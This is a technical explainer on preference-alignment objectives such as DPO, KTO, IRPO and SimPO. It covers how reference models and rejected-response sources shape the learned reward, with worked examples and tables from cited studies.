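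*A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) takes another explanation from earlier work, which is that when the model represents a pair's two responses similarly, lowering the probability of the rejected one would also lower the probability of the preferred one. Both explanations can be true, because the identity fixes only an average, not how the network reaches it.

### When another model wrote the responses

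In the 2023 DPO paper, Rafailov and colleagues recommend fitting a substitute reference to the preferred responses when the model that generated a public dataset is unavailable. Without this step, the reference scores text it would rarely generate, so its margins partly reflect which response is closer to its own style or format. The pairs also give little information about the answers the policy produces in use.

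The substitute differs from the missing model because it is fitted only to the preferred responses. If the developers in the flattery example had lost their SFT model and rebuilt it from those responses, the new reference would flatter 44.8% of the time instead of 40%. With the same preferences and β = 1, the ideal policy would then flatter 55% of the time instead of 50%, because the raters' judgements would count twice, once through the reference and once through the loss. Fitting both responses in each pair would avoid this, but it would also teach the model to write the rejected ones.

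Developers can't count on preference labels to correct a mismatched reference model. Yuan, Lin and colleagues show that the ideal policy reproduces the distribution of human answers only if the raters' reward equals β times the log-ratio of that distribution to the reference model's, up to a constant for each prompt. Raters would have to prefer the answers that the reference model gives less often than people do. The researchers tested this on three public datasets by estimating the log-ratio with models fine-tuned on human writing. The estimates distinguished human answers from model answers almost perfectly but agreed only weakly with the preference labels. Among responses of similar length, the agreement fell to chance or below.

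### Experiments that change the fine-tuning step

The best-known test is *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024). PPO is the reinforcement learning algorithm that RLHF commonly uses. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, and then applied DPO with pairs from SafeRLHF, a dataset of compared answers with safety labels. In a second run, they also fine-tuned the model on SafeRLHF's safe responses before applying DPO. Helpfulness is a reward model's score relative to a released model, and higher is better.

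| Fine-tuning before preference training | Safe answers, DPO | Helpfulness, DPO | Safe answers, PPO | Helpfulness, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 55.4% | −4.19 | 99.5% | 1.69 |
| Alpaca, then safe responses | 71.8% | −1.62 | 99.6% | 4.47 |

Xu and colleagues attribute DPO's gain to the smaller mismatch between the reference and the preference data. The extra step barely changed PPO's safety. PPO draws responses from the policy during training and applies the KL penalty to them, so it corrects the policy on text that the dataset doesn't cover.

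The extra fine-tuning examples were safe responses, which aren't always the preferred ones, and they teach safety directly, so some of the 16-point gain may have nothing to do with the reference. A later table in the paper lists an SFT model with 52.1% safe answers, compared with 41.6% for the Alpaca model. The first is probably the further fine-tuned model. If so, DPO added about 20 points to that model and 14 to the Alpaca model, so the closer match helped DPO by only about 6 points.

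The researchers also removed the mismatch by replacing the preference data with new responses written by the fine-tuned model and labelled by a reward model. After one round, 86.7% of answers were safe, and after four rounds 99.9% were, but helpfulness stayed near −3. On CodeContest, a set of programming competition problems, matching the data wasn't enough. Code Llama 34B solved 15.2% of the test problems after SFT and none after DPO on the dataset's own correct and incorrect programs. It solved 3.2% after iterative DPO on programs it generated itself, and 22.4% after PPO.

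A newer experiment more clearly separates the effect of the fine-tuning step from the skill it teaches. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, trained the base Llama 3.1 8B model to summarise. The first round of SFT used news articles, while the preference pairs covered Reddit posts. Some runs added a second round of SFT on Reddit summaries before DPO. The table gives the share of summaries that an automated judge preferred to the human reference summary.

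| SFT data | Reddit, before DPO | Reddit, after DPO | News, before DPO | News, after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 66.2% | 67.8% | 54.9% | 56.8% |
| News, then Reddit | 67.2% | 91.9% | 56.4% | 65.6% |

The Reddit fine-tuning raised the win rate by only about one point on its own, but it increased the gain from DPO on Reddit posts from under 2 points to almost 25. This is much stronger evidence than a comparison of final scores alone, because the two starting models were almost equally good. It still doesn't isolate the reference's effect, since the fine-tuning also changed the starting policy. Running DPO from the news-trained model with the Reddit-trained model as the reference, and vice versa, would separate the two effects.

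DPO can also undo some of what a model gained from fine-tuning on the preferred responses. In a safety task, Karouzos and colleagues paired each prompt's original response with a stronger model's response and labelled the latter as preferred. After SFT on the preferred responses alone, 99.8% of OLMo 3 7B's answers were safe. DPO on the pairs then lowered this to 74.5%. On a second category of harmful requests, the share of safe answers fell from 95.6% to 63.1%.

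We might expect this loss of safety from the ceiling on the log-ratio, because a reference that is already safe almost every time leaves DPO with no reward to gain for safety. But Llama 3.1 8B kept its safety under the same treatment, and so did OLMo under Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, which also measures reward against a reference. A well-fitted reference may therefore make such a loss possible, but it doesn't make it inevitable.

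After SFT, the preference stage may have little left to add. *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) compares methods with and without a reference after the same SFT recipe. On one 8-billion-parameter model, all methods reached preference accuracies between 49.0% and 49.6%. The paper attributes this to the model already matching most of the preferences, which kept the policy close to the frozen reference. But these accuracies are close to chance, so it is just as plausible that none of the methods learned much from the pairs.

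### Choosing a checkpoint by the preferred response's reward

Developers often pick a checkpoint by its reward margin or reward accuracy. Both depend only on the difference between the rewards of the preferred and rejected responses, so neither shows whether the preferred response has become less likely. This mattered when Tang (2026), in *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning*, trained Qwen3.5-9B as a customer service agent on 161 pairs from the agent's own past attempts. Each pair came from the step where a successful and a failed attempt at the same task diverged, with the successful attempt's action labelled as preferred.

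Tang tried 16 combinations of β, learning rate and training length, and tabulates three of them.

| β | Learning rate | Steps | Reward of preferred action | Reward margin | Reward accuracy | Result on the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 100 | +0.03 | 2.83 | 93% | Average score rose from 0.338 to 0.355 |
| 0.20 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 150 | −0.28 | 3.93 | 91% | Banking tasks collapsed to 0.01 |
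| 0.15 | 8 × 10⁻⁶ | 150 | −1.16 | 5.05 | 94% | Severe forgetting on airline and retail tasks |

The run with the largest margin and the highest accuracy did the most damage. It made the correct actions less likely than under the reference model, and widened the margin by reducing the likelihood of the wrong actions even more. According to Tang, the sign of the preferred action's reward was a better guide than margin or accuracy across all 16 runs.

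It is hard to say how much less likely the correct actions became, because the reported reward of −1.16 may or may not include β. Tang's formula for this reward leaves β out, which would mean they became about a third as likely. Common DPO code includes β in the rewards it logs, and if this reward was logged that way, their probability fell by a factor of about 2,300.

The evidence comes from one model on one benchmark, without error bars, and the training pairs came from the same tasks as the evaluation. The damaged runs also trained for longer, and one of them had a higher learning rate and a smaller β. The reward of the preferred action may have tracked only how far each policy had moved, in which case a direct estimate of the KL divergence would have worked just as well.

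A threshold of zero suits Tang's setting because the reference was the agent's own starting model, with no extra SFT on the preferred actions. If the reference has had that extra SFT, even a good run should push the rewards of preferred responses below zero, as happened with the Pythia model on Reddit summaries, so requiring a positive reward would rule out a good run. In that case, comparing the size of the fall between checkpoints of the same run seems safer than checking whether the reward is positive. The rejected responses also matter. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) shows that DPO adjusts the reference by the ratio of the preferred to the rejected distribution.

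## The rejected responses as a second reference

In the ideal case, the reference model changes the policy but not the reward that DPO learns. The rejected responses, however, can change the learned reward. Training gives a response a high reward if it appears more often among the preferred responses than among the rejected ones, so its reward depends on where the rejected responses came from. The rejected responses have this effect even when developers train an ordinary reward model without a reference model.

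### What Bradley–Terry training recovers

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, derive the baseline's exact form. Suppose that for each prompt, the preferred response comes from a distribution $p_w$ and the rejected response from a distribution $p_l$, and that the two draws are independent. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, Bradley–Terry training then recovers

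$$r(x,y) = \log \frac{p_w(y \mid x)}{p_l(y \mid x)} + c(x)$$

where $c(x)$ is a constant for each prompt. The proof is short. For two responses A and B to the same prompt, the dataset contains A as the preferred response and B as the rejected one with probability $p_w(A)\,p_l(B)$. It contains the reverse with probability $p_w(B)\,p_l(A)$. When the two meet, the odds that A carries the preferred label are therefore

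$$\frac{p_w(A)\,p_l(B)}{p_w(B)\,p_l(A)} = \frac{p_w(A)/p_l(A)}{p_w(B)/p_l(B)}$$

The Bradley–Terry model predicts odds of $e^{r(A)-r(B)}$ that A is preferred to B, and its loss is lowest when the predicted odds match the data on every pair. Setting $r$ to the log of $p_w/p_l$ achieves this, and adding a constant for each prompt doesn't change these odds.

For example, a response that makes up 6% of the preferred responses and 2% of the rejected ones gets a reward of log 3, or 1.10. If the developers replace the rejected responses with text from a model that writes this response 6% of the time, the response's reward falls to 0, although it is as good as before. The same ratio appears in noise-contrastive estimation, an older technique that trains a classifier to tell real data from noise.

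### Where independence fails

In the original DPO recipe, the preferred and rejected responses in a pair depend on each other because the rater chooses between them. In the flattery example, where raters choose flattery over a plain answer 60% of the time, flattering answers make up 44.8% of the preferred responses and 35.2% of the rejected ones. The log of $p_w/p_l$ is therefore 0.401 higher for flattery than for plain answers, while Bradley–Terry training recovers the raters' own gap of 0.405. These are close, but if raters chose flattery 95% of the time, the difference in log-ratios would be 1.96 and training would recover 2.94.

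Independence is therefore sufficient but not necessary for the Bradley–Terry model to fit. With a consistent rater and a single source, the learned reward reflects the rater's preferences, and the ratio only approximates that reward.

The two responses are far from independent when somebody produces the preferred one by editing the rejected one. Pukdee and colleagues warn that the Bradley–Terry model may then be the wrong model for the data, though training still finds the reward that fits most closely. To test this, they built two sets of artificial preferences with the same best-fitting reward, which fit only one of the sets exactly. With 131,072 comparisons, training approached that reward on both sets. The average error in the predicted preference rate was 2.8 percentage points for the set with an exact fit and 6.6 for the other. This analysis leaves out an advantage of editing, that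 the two responses share most of their wording and style.

### Best-of-N pairs

Developers often build pairs by sampling N responses from a base model and taking the best as the preferred response. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, apply their result to this case. Let $F(y)$ be the probability that a draw from the base model is no better than $y$, and $F^-(y)$ the probability that it is strictly worse. The best of N draws is $y$ if all N are no better than $y$ but not all are strictly worse, which has probability $F(y)^N - F^-(y)^N$. If the rejected response is a fresh draw from the base model, the reward is

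$$r(y) = \log \frac{F(y)^N - F^-(y)^N}{F(y) - F^-(y)} + c$$

because $F(y) - F^-(y)$ is the base model's probability of $y$. For N = 2, the fraction simplifies to $F(y) + F^-(y)$. Take four possible responses, from a (the worst) to d (the best), and two base models.

| Response | Uniform base | Best of 2 | Reward | Skewed base | Best of 2 | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.25 | 0.0625 | −1.39 | 0.10 | 0.01 | −2.30 |
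| b | 0.25 | 0.1875 | −0.29 | 0.10 | 0.03 | −1.20 |
| c | 0.25 | 0.3125 | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.05 | −0.69 |
| d | 0.25 | 0.4375 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.91 | 0.26 |

Both base models give the right order, but the gap between c and d grows from 0.34 under the uniform base to 0.96 under the skewed one. The gaps between a, b and c stay the same. The reward measures where a response ranks among the base model's outputs, so it doesn't measure how much better d is than c. Response c ranks just above the middle under the uniform base and in the bottom third under the skewed one.

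The gaps are finite only because some labels are wrong. A fresh draw from the base model can be better than both of the first two. In pairs of c and d, d is labeled as preferred 58% of the time under the uniform base and 72% under the skewed one.

Developers usually take the rejected response from the same N candidates, picking either a random one or the worst. A perfect judge then labels every pair correctly, so no finite reward fits the data best. Pukdee and colleagues show that if the reward model's outputs are bounded, the learned reward approaches the independent case as N grows, so the formula is more accurate for large N than for N = 2.

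A larger N also widens the gaps. Under the uniform base, c and d are 0.34 apart at N = 2 and 2.24 apart at N = 8. Wider gaps are easier to learn from a few pairs, but at large N the preferred response is nearly always d, so the data contain little information about how a compares with b.

The experiments support this trade-off, though less clearly on real text. On artificial data with few pairs, reward models trained with a large N ranked responses most accurately. From 8,192 pairs on, N = 2 did at least as well, and at 131,072 pairs it led N = 8 by up to 10 points. On responses from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to UltraFeedback prompts, a small N never did better than a large one. But a small N saved computing time, since 8,192 pairs with N = 2 gave the same accuracy as 2,048 pairs with N = 16 and needed half as many generated responses.

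Pukdee and colleagues also changed the base distribution by making responses in a chosen band of scores more or less common. They predicted that accuracy would improve if more of the base model's outputs scored between the responses that the test compares. On SafeRLHF, adding low-scoring responses raised accuracy and adding high-scoring ones lowered it substantially. On GSM8K, removing medium-scoring responses helped, while adding high-scoring ones hurt. On UltraFeedback, adding responses in the middle or upper range lowered accuracy. The SafeRLHF result fits the prediction best. The explanation for GSM8K is less convincing because it depends on where the scores of the test responses happened to fall. These experiments measured only the accuracy of reward models, and the researchers leave the effect on a trained policy to later work.

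### Both baselines in one formula

For DPO, the recovered reward goes into the formula for the ideal policy, which gives

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \left(\frac{p_w(y \mid x)}{p_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

DPO starts from the reference model and adjusts it according to how the preferred responses differ from the rejected ones. If the rejected responses come from the reference model and β = 1, then $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ cancels with the rejected-response distribution $p_l$, and the ideal policy is $p_w$, the distribution of preferred responses. DPO then has the same target as fine-tuning directly on the preferred responses.

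When β is below 1, DPO goes beyond imitating the preferred responses. In the example with the uniform base model as the reference, response d makes up 44% of the preferred responses. The ideal policy produces d 44% of the time at β = 1, 58% at β = 0.5 and 97% at β = 0.1.

The opposite case arises when developers have fine-tuned the reference on the preferred responses, so that $p_w$ roughly equals $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Won, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Information*, ask which rejected responses would then lead DPO to a chosen target policy. Their answer is the formula above solved for the rejected distribution:

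$$p_l(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \left(\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{\pi^*(y \mid x)}\right)^{\beta}$$

Some researchers recommend a strong contrast between the chosen and rejected responses and others a minimal one, as Won and colleagues note. By their formula, the right contrast depends on the target and on β. Suppose 80% of the reference model's answers are safe and the target is 95%. At β = 1, 46% of the rejected responses should be safe. At β = 0.1, 77% should be, slightly below the reference's rate.

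They tested the formula on small artificial distributions, where DPO recovered the target policy more closely than four alternative losses did. Since they built the data to satisfy the theory's assumptions, the test confirms the algebra but provides little evidence about real datasets.

### Pairs from different models

*DCRM* (2025) sorts common preference datasets by where their responses and labels come from. In some, a single model writes both responses and a reward model labels them. In others, different models or people write the responses, and a reward model or a language model judges each pair. In a third group, the labels are fixed in advance, so the stronger model's response is always preferred.

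Fixed labels fit the independence assumption well, because the two models write their responses separately. The learned reward is then the log of the ratio of the stronger model's probability to the weaker model's. It includes every difference between the two models, whether or not anyone cares about it.

Suppose the stronger model uses bullet points in 60% of its answers and the weaker one in 40%, and bullet points make no difference to quality. If the reference uses them half the time, the ideal policy uses them in 69% of its answers at β = 1 and in 99.97% at β = 0.1. Real training stops well short of the ideal but pushes in the same direction. If a judge instead labels each pair separately, either model's answer can win, so training rewards a stylistic habit only to the extent that it correlates with winning.

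*More is Less* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that using responses from more than one model was particularly damaging to safety training. The team fine-tuned six models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, then ran DPO on pairs built from 10,000 SafeRLHF prompts. In one version, GPT-4o wrote every preferred response and the model in training wrote the rejected one. In another, a reward model chose the best and worst responses from a pool written by eleven models. In a third, the reward model chose both from the trained model's own responses. The table gives the share of 100 harmful requests that led to a fully harmful answer, as judged by GPT-4o.

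| Model | GPT-4o preferred, own rejected | Best and worst of eleven models | Best and worst of own responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 53% | 25% | 10% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56% | 30% | 16% |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 30% | 4% | 1% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 52% | 5% | 3% |
| Qwen2 7B | 66% | 30% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 66% | 39% | 29% |

Wang and colleagues suggest that the models learned superficial differences between the sources. When GPT-4o's responses were the preferred ones, the DPO loss fell almost to zero within the first few steps, and a linear classifier separated them from the rejected responses almost perfectly. This could happen because, under the formula, the reward for refusing a harmful request is zero if both sources refuse it equally often, which leaves only the difference in wording to reward.

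However, the first and third columns differ in more than the source. Unlike the first, the third uses a reward model to select the safer response, so its labels carry much more information about safety. The second and third columns both use a reward model, and they differ by about 8 points on average, compared with 39.5 for the first and third. The result also depends on the measure, since on a keyword-based measure of the same attacks, the pool of eleven models did at least as well as the model's own responses in all six cases. The evidence against fixed labels is therefore much stronger than the evidence against mixing sources.

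It is also unclear which superficial differences caused the harm. Wang and colleagues tried three corrections on pairs whose preferred responses came from the original human-labelled dataset. The attack success rate was 51% without correction, 49% after matching the average lengths of preferred and rejected responses, 60% after removing formatting marks, and 53% after keeping only pairs with equal relevance scores. On five general benchmarks, all the ways of building pairs performed about equally well.

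### Weak responses paired with weaker ones

If training rewards the difference between two sources, the preferred responses needn't be better than what the model already writes. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* by pairing weak responses with weaker ones. They removed every UltraFeedback response written by a model close to Llama 3.2 3B in strength, or stronger, and trained two Llama models on the rest. In a further experiment, they trained Llama 3.1 8B with its own responses as the preferred ones and the 3B model's as the rejected ones. The table gives average scores on eight benchmarks.

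| Model and data | Before training | SFT on preferred responses | DPO on pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, weak UltraFeedback | 57.8 | 54.0 | 59.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, weak UltraFeedback | 63.9 | 56.1 | 64.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, own over 3B's responses | 63.9 | 62.7 | 64.3 |

Fine-tuning on the preferred responses made the models worse, but DPO on the same responses made them slightly better. Reversing the labels in the last experiment lowered the score to 63.2, so the gain came from the direction of the difference between the preferred and rejected responses, not from DPO training in general.

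The method can also match much more expensive data. Geng and colleagues trained the SFT version of Tülu 3 8B on preferred responses from Qwen 2.5 3B and rejected responses from Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which raised its average over eleven benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4. Training on the original Tülu 3 data, which used responses from models of up to about 70 billion parameters and labels from GPT-4o, gave 63.0. When GPT-4o labeled the Qwen pairs, instead of the 3B model's response always being preferred, the average was 62.9.

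An experiment on formatting shows the same mechanism acting on pure style. Llama 3.2 3B wrote 5.9 bold section headings per answer on average. After DPO on pairs that preferred three headings to two, it wrote 81.1, turning nearly every word into a heading. Reversing the preference lowered the average to 1.1, and pairs with three headings on both sides barely changed it (6.1). SFT on the responses with three headings lowered it to 4.4. The formula alone doesn't predict the 81 headings, because neither side of the data contains such a response, so the network must have extended the difference between the two sides far beyond the examples.

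A larger quality gap between the chosen and rejected responses helps only up to a point. Geng and colleagues built 21 datasets from pairs of Qwen models and had GPT-4o rate the responses from 1 to 5. Performance rose with the average gap until the gap reached about 0.55, then levelled off. Pairing the 72B model with the 32B or 14B model made Tülu worse than before training. In those pairs, both responses were much better than Tülu's own, and both became less likely during training, so DPO may have suppressed good answers along with mediocre ones.

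*What Matters in Data for DPO?* finds instead that the quality of the preferred responses matters most, and that a stronger contrast between preferred and rejected responses helps largely because it brings in better preferred ones. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) places more importance on the rejected response, and recommends choosing one whose reward is two standard deviations below the mean for the prompt.

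Geng and colleagues' findings may explain part of the disagreement. Preferred responses from Qwen 3B raised the average by 6.2 points, but those from Qwen 1.5B, which is far weaker than Tülu, raised it by only 2.1. Once the preferred responses were about as good as Tülu's own, better ones added little. An experiment could therefore find that either the preferred or the rejected responses matter more, depending on whether its preferred responses start below that level and whether the quality gap between the two is already large enough.

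### The source of the preferred responses as a reference

Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *IRPO*, use the dataset's own baseline in place of a reference model. Their method, Implicit policy Regularized Preference Optimization, treats the unknown source of the preferred responses as an implicit policy. They argue that it is generally better than the usual reference, so the policy should stay close to it. They also penalise text that the source of the rejected responses would be likely to write. The objective is

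$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y) - \beta \log p_l(y \mid x)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, p_w\big)$$

and its ideal policy is proportional to $(p_w/p_l)\,e^{r/\beta}$. The ratio $p_w/p_l$ appears where the reference model's probability would normally be. The loss is the DPO loss with the reference margin replaced by the difference in $\log(p_w/p_l)$ between the two responses.

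Neither $p_w$ nor $p_l$ is known, so Jang and colleagues estimate their ratio with a discriminator, a second model that learns to predict whether a response came from the preferred or the rejected side. If a perfect discriminator gives a response a probability $d$ of being from the preferred side, then $p_w/p_l = d/(1-d)$. Suppose it gives the preferred response 0.8 and the rejected one 0.3. The ratios are 4 and 0.43, and their logs differ by 2.23, so the policy margin must exceed 2.23 before the loss on the pair falls below 0.69. This extra margin varies with how easily the discriminator tells the two responses apart, whereas SimPO requires the same extra margin on every pair.

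This has a cost when the sides differ in style. If the two draws are independent, the reward recovered from the labels is itself $\log(p_w/p_l)$, and the ideal policy becomes

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \left(\frac{p_w(y \mid x)}{p_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1 + 1/\beta}$$

The ratio now counts twice, as the reward and as the baseline, so any accidental difference between the sources counts twice too. The ratio is also a poor measure of fluency. A meaningless string that both sources almost never write can have a ratio close to 1, whereas an ordinary reference model would give it almost no probability. Starting from a fluent model and training briefly presumably keeps the policy away from such text.

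The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2. The normalised version of IRPO divides log-probabilities by response length. The two Llama rows have the same starting model but different preference data.

| Starting model | DPO | IRPO | IRPO, normalised | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 39.0% | 40.0% | 41.3% | 43.5% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, second dataset | 46.6% | 48.3% | 52.3% | 50.7% |
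| Mistral-7B-Base, after SFT | 15.1% | 12.9% | 17.8% | 21.8% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 25.4% | 28.1% | 28.0% | 32.8% |

The normalised version beat DPO in all four settings but beat SimPO in only one. Jang and colleagues report gains of up to 15.4 points over comparably simple methods. That figure is the gain in raw win rate over DPO for Mistral-7B-Instruct, and the length-controlled gain is 2.7 points. The main practical advantage of IRPO is that it leaves only β to tune besides the learning rate, while SimPO also needs a value for its margin. However, IRPO requires training a discriminator.

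### KTO's reference point

Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), which Ethayarajh and colleagues proposed in 2024, uses single responses labeled desirable or undesirable. It has no rejected response to compare against, so it compares each response's log-ratio with a reference point $z$ instead. The log-ratio should be above $z$ for a desirable response and below it for an undesirable one.

In theory, $z$ is the KL divergence of the policy from the reference, which is the average log-ratio of the policy's own responses. Generating new responses at every step would be slow, so KTO reuses the responses already in the batch. It pairs each prompt with the response to the next prompt, so that the two don't match, and averages the log-ratios:

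$$z = \max\left(0,\; \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{i+1} \mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{i+1} \mid x_i)}\right)$$

Here $m$ is the number of examples, and the last prompt is paired with the first response. KTO treats $z$ as a fixed number when it computes the gradient. If four mismatched examples have log-ratios of 0.5, −0.3, 0.4 and 0.2, $z$ is 0.2. A desirable response with a log-ratio of 0.1 is below this reference point, even though training has made it more probable.

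The estimate is biased because the policy would rarely answer a prompt with a response to a different prompt. Training could greatly change the policy's real answers while barely changing the probabilities of mismatched text, and $z$ would then be too low. A single $z$ for the whole batch also can't remove the separate constant that each prompt adds to the reward, whereas DPO cancels it by comparing two responses to the same prompt.

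## Objectives without a reference model

Several preference losses have no reference model and score a response by the policy's own log-probability. The simplest one deletes the denominator from the DPO loss:

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)]\big)$$

Removing the reference model from the DPO loss sets the reference margin to zero on every pair. A reference model that gave all responses the same probability would produce an identical training run, so removing the reference model replaces its baseline with a uniform one.

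### A uniform reference and an entropy bonus

Suppose a prompt has $N$ possible responses and the reference gives each a probability of $1/N$. The KL penalty then becomes

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \text{uniform}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\log \pi(y \mid x)\big] + \log N = \log N - H(\pi)$$

where $H(\pi)$ is the entropy of the policy, a measure of how evenly it spreads its probability. Since $\log N$ is a constant, maximising reward minus β times this penalty is the same as maximising reward plus β times entropy. Liu and colleagues prove that the loss above corresponds to this objective, which reinforcement learning researchers call maximum entropy reinforcement learning. The ideal policy is proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$, with no reference probability in front.

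Without a reference model, if raters prefer w to l three to one and β = 1, the ideal policy has odds of 3:1 regardless of which model training started from. Hu and colleagues wanted this target, which DPO misses. The gradient on a pair also no longer shrinks just because the policy has improved on a bad reference.

The drawback is that a uniform reference gives fluent text and random tokens the same probability. Ziegler and colleagues' setup allows more than $10^{112}$ continuations, so a single good one would need a reward about 260β higher than all the others to be as probable as the rest combined. An SFT reference gives nearly all of those strings a negligible probability. In practice, a policy trained without a reference stays fluent because it starts from a fluent model and training is short. The objective does little to keep it fluent.

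### What plain probability favours

Without a reference model in the denominator, a response scores well if it is probable for any reason, including because it uses stock phrases or repeats habits from pretraining. In the earlier example, the SFT model flatters the user in 40% of its answers. Before any preference training, log-probability alone favours the other answers by 0.41, while DPO scores both kinds at zero.

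Plain probability also favours short responses, because every extra token lowers the total, but training on this score produces longer text. Suppose two responses have 100 and 300 tokens, each token with a probability of 0.5. When the short response is preferred, the policy margin starts at +139, and at β = 0.1 the pair has almost no weight. When the long response is preferred, the weight is almost 1, and the policy must raise that response's average token probability from 0.5 to 0.79 to match the short one. Nearly all the training signal therefore comes from pairs in which the longer response was preferred. In DPO, the reference's log-probability also falls with length, so much of this effect cancels.

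Liu and colleagues tested the plain loss on the Mistral model from their β experiments. They tuned β separately for each kind of reward. The score is the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, and length is in tokens.

| Reward | Score | Ranking accuracy | Output length | Best β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | 7.57% | 43.5% | 205 | – |
| Log-ratio to the SFT model (DPO) | 16.25% | 60.5% | 359 | 0.01 |
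| Log-probability alone | 12.84% | 69.7% | 745 | 100 |
| Log-ratio to the prompt-free probability | 13.63% | 60.2% | 389 | 0.01 |

The model trained on log-probability alone ranked the most pairs correctly but scored the lowest of the three trained models, and its answers were twice as long as DPO's. The probability it gave to the end-of-response token also differed less between preferred and rejected responses.

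The best β was 100, which looks extreme. Liu and colleagues suggest that the added entropy helps prevent degenerate text. The gradient weight could also explain why such a large β works. At β = 100, a pair has a weight of 0.99995 when the policy margin is −0.1 and 0.00005 when it is +0.1. A pair therefore has almost no effect on training once the policy ranks it correctly by even a small margin, which limits how far the policy moves.

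The last row of the table rewards relevance to the prompt. By Bayes' theorem,

$$\log p(x \mid y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log p(y) + \log p(x)$$

where $p(y)$ is the probability that the SFT model gives the response without seeing the prompt. The final term is the same for both responses and cancels. What remains measures how well one could guess the prompt from the response.

Suppose a vague, polite answer has a log-probability of −60 with the prompt and −62 without it, and a detailed recipe has −90 and −150. Log-probability alone ranks the vague answer higher by 30, but the relevance score, which subtracts the log-probability without the prompt, ranks the recipe higher by 58. This corrects the bias toward stock phrases. Training with the relevance score produced outputs about as short as DPO's but scored 2.6 points lower, perhaps because both responses in a typical pair are already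 on topic and differ in other ways.

### SimPO

Simple Preference Optimization (SimPO), which Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) proposed in *SimPO*, divides each log-probability by the number of tokens $|y|$ and adds a target margin γ. If $a_w$ and $a_l$ are the resulting averages per token for the preferred and rejected responses, the loss on a pair is

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(a_w - a_l) - \gamma\big)$$

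Values of β between 2 and 2.5 and γ between 0.5 and 1.5 generally worked well. For a response of 300 tokens, a β of 2 multiplies the total log-probability by 0.007, which is close to the best values of β for DPO, although 2 looks far larger.

With β = 2 and a margin of γ = 1, the loss falls below 0.69 only when the preferred response's average log-probability exceeds the rejected one's by more than 0.5, which makes its tokens about 1.65 times as probable on average. If the averages are −0.8 and −1.0, the weight on the pair is 0.65, compared with 0.40 without the margin. If labels favor one response three to one, the margin also raises the best-fitting reward gap from 1.10 to 1.78, but responses that raters like equally still get a gap of zero.

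Meng and colleagues removed each addition in turn. The figures are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Loss | Mistral-7B-Base, after SFT | Mistral-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 15.1% | 26.8% |
| SimPO | 21.5% | 32.1% |
| SimPO without the margin | 16.8% | 30.9% |
| SimPO without length normalisation | 11.9% | 19.1% |

Without length normalisation, SimPO performed worse than DPO and produced long, repetitive text. The correlation between a response's length and its average log-probability was 0.82 for this version, 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for full SimPO. Removing the reference model therefore isn't enough to explain SimPO's advantage over DPO. On the base model, most of that advantage also disappears without the margin.

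SimPO has no explicit substitute for the KL penalty. Meng and colleagues still found a reasonably small KL divergence from the starting model on preferred responses, which they attribute to a small learning rate, varied preference data and the tendency of language models to keep what they already know. They acknowledge that the model could in principle reach a low loss while its text degenerates. As they increased the target margin γ, reward accuracy kept improving, but the win rate rose and then fell.

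Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, derive the core of SimPO from the entropy objective but treat length normalisation and the margin as practical additions outside the derivation. With length normalisation, the coefficient β/|y| also multiplies the normaliser $\log Z(x)$, which then no longer cancels between responses of different lengths. The equivalence with maximum entropy reinforcement learning therefore holds better for the plain loss than for SimPO as people use it.

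### Losses with a likelihood term

Contrastive Preference Optimization keeps the plain loss and adds ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred response:

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta \times \text{policy margin}\big) - \lambda \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$$

*Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2024) introduced the method of that name for machine translation. According to *InPars+* (2025), a paper on generating training data for search systems, the method compares a human translation, one from a stronger model such as GPT-4 and one from the model in training, and uses an automatic quality metric to label translations as preferred or rejected. *InPars+* also describes the loss as an upper bound on DPO's, with a uniform prior in place of the reference. On a single pair, the uniform version exceeds the DPO loss only if the reference model gives the preferred translation a lower probability than the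 rejected one, so the bound depends on an assumption about the reference.

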